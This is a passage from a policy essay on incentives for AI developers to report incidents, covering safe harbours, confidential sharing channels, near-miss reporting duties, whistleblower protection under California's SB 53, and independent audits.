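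Supporters and opponents of reporting disagree about how serious the legal risk is. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that reports could lead to lawsuits and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to succeed. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argued that good reporting reduces the risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting and fixing problems is evidence that it did.

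Jeanmarie's argument is sound for a developer that spotted the deleted appointments on Monday and fixed the update on Tuesday. It offers little to a developer that ignored an alarm for weeks and would prove it by reporting, yet officials need that developer's report most.

### Proposals that make reporting cheaper

GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect a developer from some of the consequences of a report if it comes forward early and candidly. Immunity for the incident would weaken deterrence, as too large a discount does in Kaplow and Shavell's model. Immunity for the report alone is a smaller concession, and the 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is a precedent. It bars plaintiffs from using the victim company's report as evidence, but they can still demand the logs and emails that the company would have had anyway.

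This would remove the extra harm that comes from writing a frank account, but victims would still have to know that an incident happened before they could ask for the logs. RubyGems knew in May that it was under attack but didn't know whom to ask until September. A safe harbour would therefore be fairer if it applied only to developers that had told the people they harmed.

Another proposal, from Arnold and Llerena, is to let developers report anonymously or in groups, so that governments can collect information without punishing companies that look for problems. This would protect frontier developers less, because there are so few of them.

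The Frontier Model Forum prefers a private channel among companies. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. The forum argues that such sharing collapses if members fear penalties or lawsuits, and that governments should not let participation trigger a duty to report. It says the first year led to concrete improvements, but it is assessing its own scheme, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how exactly members used the agreement. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not part of it.

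The main objection to all these channels is that secrecy removes the public pressure that makes companies act. A developer could report a break-in to officials, consider its duty done and face no questions from customers, journalists or its own staff. In the American study of safety press releases, other workplaces improved only because the failure was public. A confidential report can replace that pressure only if the official who reads it has the power and the staff to demand changes. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears most of the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They want governments to be able to publish information where appropriate, and note that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, asked many of the best questions about Hugging Face.

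Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to teach lessons and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. A regulator that fines people for what they report will receive fewer voluntary reports. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another where citizens can file complaints that trigger an audit. Officials could also keep prompt reports confidential for a time while naming any developer that failed to report. Journalists could then criticise the failure to report without punishing developers that came forward.

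### Proposals that make hiding riskier

GovAI wants developers to be required to report near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would make it illegal to keep quiet about many events that developers don't have to report now. The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting criteria would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague rules differently. Both the Forum and Jeanmarie would keep the sharing of near-misses voluntary.

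Wider rules would burden the forum's members, but the concern about the number of reports is reasonable. No state office could read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged. Voluntary reporting is a poor substitute, though, because companies have the least reason to volunteer near-misses. Arnold and Llerena propose regular summary reports for most events and rapid notice only for the worst, which would keep the number of reports manageable.

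A wider duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for reportable events, as in the earlier example of the log review, and near-misses are the easiest of these to avoid finding.

GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company that runs it. These would make it harder for companies to rely on anonymity, and would have shortened RubyGems's wait. A company could still hide an incident that left no trace outside its own systems.

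Information about those incidents is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who found the deleted appointments would probably fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but mostly for reporting something they reasonably believe to be illegal. A company that stays silent about an incident below the reporting threshold may not be breaking any law, so the narrow reporting trigger also weakens this protection.

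Companies can object that wider protection for whistleblowers would expose trade secrets and encourage complaints from disgruntled staff. Having staff report to a regulator rather than a newspaper reduces the risk to trade secrets. Managers might also respond by telling fewer people about incidents, which would make it harder to spread the lessons inside the company.

### Proposals that make developers look

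A developer can avoid every duty described so far by not finding out about incidents. To address this, GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses. Arnold and Llerena add that requiring a developer to report the results of its risk assessments, without setting a minimum standard for them, gives it an incentive to skip them or do them badly.

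Compulsory audits go further, because an outsider decides what to examine. Newsom's order asked officials to consider placing independent auditors inside developers' offices, and the November recommendations include independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. California's existing laws require much less. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates state-approved auditors but requires nobody to hire them. A court may consider an audit when deciding whether a developer is liable for harm, but may not treat it as conclusive, so developers have a modest incentive to get one. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029 but doesn't require audits either.

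METR's review of Anthropic brought the fourth serious incident to light, which is some evidence that outsiders help find what companies miss. But Anthropic had invited METR, and auditors may see less at a reluctant company that is required to admit them. Auditors can also miss things, and companies that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones, which is why California's new laws set standards for independence. Audit findings can also end up in court, so without some protection, a company may define an audit's scope as narrowly as the law allows.

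State audit rules also face opposition from Washington. Moses notes that the Justice Department has a task force targeting California's AI laws, among others, and expects federal resistance to any binding safety requirement. Even without a legal challenge, California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approved auditors, and compulsory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. Until then, whether a frontier developer's tests are searched for incidents depends largely on the developer and any outside reviewers it lets in.
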